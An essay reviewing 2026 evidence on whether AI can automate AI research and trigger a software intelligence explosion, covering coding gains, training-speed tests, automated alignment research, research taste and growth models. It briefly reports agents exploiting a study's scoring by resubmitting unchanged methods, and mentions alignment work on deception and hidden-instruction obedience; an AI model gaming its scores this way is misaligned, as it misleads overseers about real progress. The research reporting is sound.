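Nobody knows how far AI could improve through software alone. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could rise by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion before reaching effective limits, which it equates to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. Ord lists several reasons progress might stop earlier, including the limits of neural networks as a method and a lack of training data in many subjects.

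### The Goodhart singularity

In May 2026, *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) made the lack of data the centre of a new objection. Reed grants that AI may soon take over AI research, but denies that this would quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything. He argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without problems to practise on, and that for most skills only the real world supplies them. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its tests, and would seem to be approaching superintelligence until someone used it in the real world.

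Reed cites the unevenness of AI abilities as evidence. Companies improve their models partly by building practice environments, and one supplier says an engineer spends about a week on an environment that fixes a single weakness. AI has become good at programming because the internet contains a huge amount of code, and code is the work itself. For most other jobs there is plenty of writing about the work but no record of anyone doing it. For example, Claude can write convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion, but Reed says it isn't great at playing it.

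Reed considers three solutions to this problem. AI could learn from fewer examples, as people do, but that doesn't help when there are no relevant examples. AI could practise in simulations, but a simulation of a market would have to include what millions of customers want, and they reveal this only when someone offers them a product. Or the AI researchers could invent a way for AI to learn on the job, and then send it out to learn everything else. He doubts that they could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on.

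Even programming has this difficulty. Reed notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test.

The essay is a stronger argument against sudden superintelligence in every field than against an explosion in AI research. As Chan and colleagues point out, AI systems can test changes to their own software and keep the ones that speed up their progress. If this worked well enough, it might produce a system with superhuman skill in programming, mathematics and AI research but little experience of anything else. Its owners could then broaden its experience by putting millions of copies to work and pooling what they learned. Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible and thinks it will come through this kind of deployment. The disagreement is then about how long the copies would need, and companies that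 already sell AI to many customers have a head start.

Reed may also underestimate how much a capable system can learn within a single task. The AI that redesigned the stent learned from a handful of simulations and didn't need to practise on thousands of earlier stents. But it needed a roughly accurate simulator of how metal bends, and nothing similar exists for two of Reed's examples, winning an election and running a large company.

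Chan and colleagues accept much of this for subjects such as biology, where they expect real-world feedback to be slower, noisier and more expensive. They add that even AI that is superhuman at everything might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time.

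## What AI contributes to AI research

AI companies already use their models for a lot of AI research, so there is now some evidence of how well the models do it. The work includes writing code for experiments, adjusting programs until they score better, deciding what to try next, and coming up with new methods. A model can be excellent at one of these jobs and poor at another, but Good's argument assumes that it can do them all.

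### Writing code

In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark points out that much of AI researchers' work consists of tasks that might take a person a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, so a lot of ordinary research work was already within reach.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote and which relies on company data that outsiders can't check. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code that Anthropic added to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than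 quality. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. These fixes are useful, but they don't make the next model arrive four times sooner. Anthropic has also found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, much as Demirer and colleagues found that releases lagged behind coding. Claude now reviews proposed changes too. Anthropic tested it on older changes and found that it would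 have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website.

Outside researchers have also found that AI agents can handle the engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions and six days for each. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results, and needed help with only one software fault. Before the tests, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

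### Raising a known score

Anthropic gives every new model the same test. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to cut its running time as far as it can, and the faster version counts only if its results are still correct. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

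The comparison between models is informative, though Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up in real training. Code that can be made 52 times as fast spends about 98 percent of its time on avoidable work. But companies have already removed most of the waste from the code that trains their largest models. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

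Scores can also guide research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that would correct it in a small language model. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and the copies shared their results as they went.

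A separate program scored each attempt on three to five public tests. For each test, it measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed, then took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on one test and none on another would score zero, so the agents had to improve the model's score on every test. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

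The agents reduced all ten problems, and the improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for methods and received 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing its results, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's other abilities, but many good methods probably do no better on the first try. Repeated testing gave the AI the same kind of advantage that the Wright brothers got from their wind tunnel.

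Chen and colleagues also caught the agents trying to exploit the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

In the part of the study closest to self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of examples in about 60 hours. Trained on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated test of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full training.

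So a weaker AI can do part of the work of finishing a stronger one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires more than this for recursive self-improvement. Each system must help produce a successor that can make the next improvement with less work, or a bigger one with the same resources, and these gains must continue from one system to the next. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the repaired Opus was better at repairing its successor, and there is no obvious reason why a more honest model would be.

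### Choosing what to try

AI researchers use "taste" to mean skill at choosing which problems matter, which experiments to run, which results to trust and when to give up. Anthropic says people are still better than Claude at this, but it has measured some progress.

Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026, each when a researcher was about to go in an unhelpful direction. It showed each model only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It favored Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, over the researcher 51 percent of the time. In April 2026, it favored Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time.

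The 64 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because the researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases. On another 127 occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If both figures held for research decisions generally, Mythos Preview would win more than half the time only if researchers chose badly more than two thirds of the time (0.68 × 64 + 0.32 × 20 ≈ 50). The 20 percent figure does suggest that the judge wasn't simply favouring Claude's suggestions. For now, the test is better evidence that Claude can give a useful second opinion than that it can run a project.

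Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could run a research project. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, couldn't find the answers online. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would any conference submission.

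The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in the first 14 hours, abandoned them all after small tests, and wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind would work. Its reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent still had about 110 hours left. Both agents relied heavily on artificial or hand-picked data, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

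Each agent could send its paper for review to a copy of the model that saw only the finished document. In fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents usually responded by adding caveats or making smaller claims, even though they needed to run a better experiment or start over.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement will soon produce superintelligent AI. They repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same faults, though this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. Newer models may do better. But the faults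 were basic enough that the result probably doesn't depend on how strict the reviewers were.

Chen and colleagues' agents succeeded with the same model, Opus 4.8, and the main difference was probably the feedback. Half an hour of training was enough for them to see from a score whether a method had worked, and a leaderboard showed which one to build on. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no score to follow, which is when taste matters most. The reviews they got showed that the paper was weak but not which of many possible changes would rescue it.

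### Having new ideas

In Kirgis and colleagues' study, both papers' original authors found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. But when those hypotheses failed, the agents replaced them with narrower, less interesting ones. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a lack of creative problem-solving, though some of them prefer to call it poor judgement or an inability to let go of an early belief.

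Agents with a score to follow tended to stay close to the literature. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98 percent of the agents' methods for stopping a model from agreeing with users' mistakes trained the model on better answers it had written itself, an approach that built on a published method. For power-seeking behaviour, 95 percent used a standard technique that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The agents did switch when another approach scored better, and relying on a few kinds of method didn't seem to hurt their results.

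Chen and colleagues also tried two runs in which a language model rejected any method that wasn't new enough. On a scale of 1 to 100, the winning methods' novelty rose from 39 to 64 for one problem and from 42 to 66 for the other, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. As with the imaginary creatures in AlienBench, the model could depart from the familiar when required to. The more novel methods did at least as well on the tests the agents were optimising. In a broader check of behaviour, the more novel method for power-seeking did much better than the usual one, but the one for agreeing with users did worse.

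Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. The team suggests that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That is reasonable for well-studied problems with good tests. But the agents in both groups had read the same human research, so the experiment shows only that one more human idea added little to the thousands already published.

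An Anthropic employee said in 2026 that "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them" much faster than before. But the company says its staff, working with these models, now have far more ideas than they can pursue, so choosing among them is a bottleneck in AI research too.

### Where past progress came from

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up AI research without ever having a brilliant idea, because such ideas are rare in the field. Its two examples are the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and mixture-of-experts, which saves computing by using only part of a network for each fragment of text. In the years between such ideas, researchers mostly made models bigger, saw what broke and fixed it, which is the kind of work Claude is good at.

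Studies of past progress give this some support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly each input has grown. The computing power used to train leading models has grown by 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that software efficiency has also grown, by about 3 times a year for the main stage of training. Estimates that cover all stages range from 3.5 times (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) to 10 times (Ho, 2026).

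If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, their combined effect grows 13.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, computing power accounts for 58 percent of that growth. If efficiency instead grows 10-fold a year, computing power's share falls to 40 percent. Computing power therefore explains roughly half of recent progress, though this estimate is very uncertain.

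Only part of the other half is new concepts. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data, such as filtering out bad text and building better practice problems. Some of this work is closer to editing than invention, and companies could give much of it to AI.

It may also be wrong to give software and computing power separate shares of the credit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that software efficiency had improved about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. This fits Chan and colleagues' warning that some software improvements pay off only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which T is computing power, A is the quality of the algorithms and C is capability:

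C = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further, even to 1,000, has no effect. If the real relationship were anything like this, a million automated researchers with brilliant ideas would soon have to wait for more chips.

Anthropic's argument also doesn't show that rare ideas matter little. In Boden's terms, most of the incremental work since 2017 has explored a space that the transformer opened. Without that idea, researchers would have been scaling up and repairing something worse. Anthropic concedes that the present trend could stall, and that restarting it might take a new idea on the scale of the transformer. AI could therefore speed up research for years without such an idea and still need one later.

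### Is the loop getting stronger?

AI progress has sped up. According to Anthropic, the length of tasks models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. But this doesn't show that AI is causing the acceleration. The world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and leading companies' staff two- to threefold. Cunningham and colleagues count acceleration as self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in those inputs.

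They calculate how much a better model would have to help researchers for progress to keep accelerating. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They assume that research effort and efficiency have both been tripling each year, which makes r, the returns to research, equal to 1. Progress then keeps accelerating only if those 4.5 points more than double research effort, which means each point must raise research effort by roughly 15 percent.

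They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's researchers now get four times as much done, that gain is 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9 percent. At 15 percent per point, the researchers would be getting more than nine times as much done.

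The 9 percent figure is probably too high as an average over the whole period. The fourfold gain comes from a poll about Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic itself thinks respondents overestimated. The gain is also only in what people produce, while research effort includes computing power too. If labour is only a third of the input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, quadrupling it raises total research effort by about 60 percent, or only 3 percent per point.

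But the average may understate the recent rate. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of those 16 points, the rate over that stretch would have been 19 percent per point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. If r were 2 instead of 1, about 8 percent per point would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it seems to be getting stronger. One sign of this is OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth reflects how much OpenAI values the work, but doesn't measure how much faster its models are improving.

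Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion from its own figures. It says the evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never develops good taste, because people can spend their time on setting direction, which is a few percent of the work. But, as Thorstad's point about bottlenecks implies, the work that people still do would limit the total speed-up. The gains would keep compounding only if AI took over more and more of that work.

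Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model-building much more than others, which would produce spurts of growth. Suppose a training run has two necessary steps that each cost $50 million in computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step 90 percent cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Further improvements to it could save at most another $5 million, so progress would become very slow unless AI also learned to improve the other step. Like Reed, they think progress may accelerate in skills that are easy to check before it accelerates in the skills that matter to most of the economy.

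AI companies could measure the strength of the loop much better than outsiders can. They could randomly give some research teams an older model for a few months and compare the teams' progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of this general kind. Like Chan and colleagues, they want a breakdown of research spending, and they found no public data on spending on running AI researchers.
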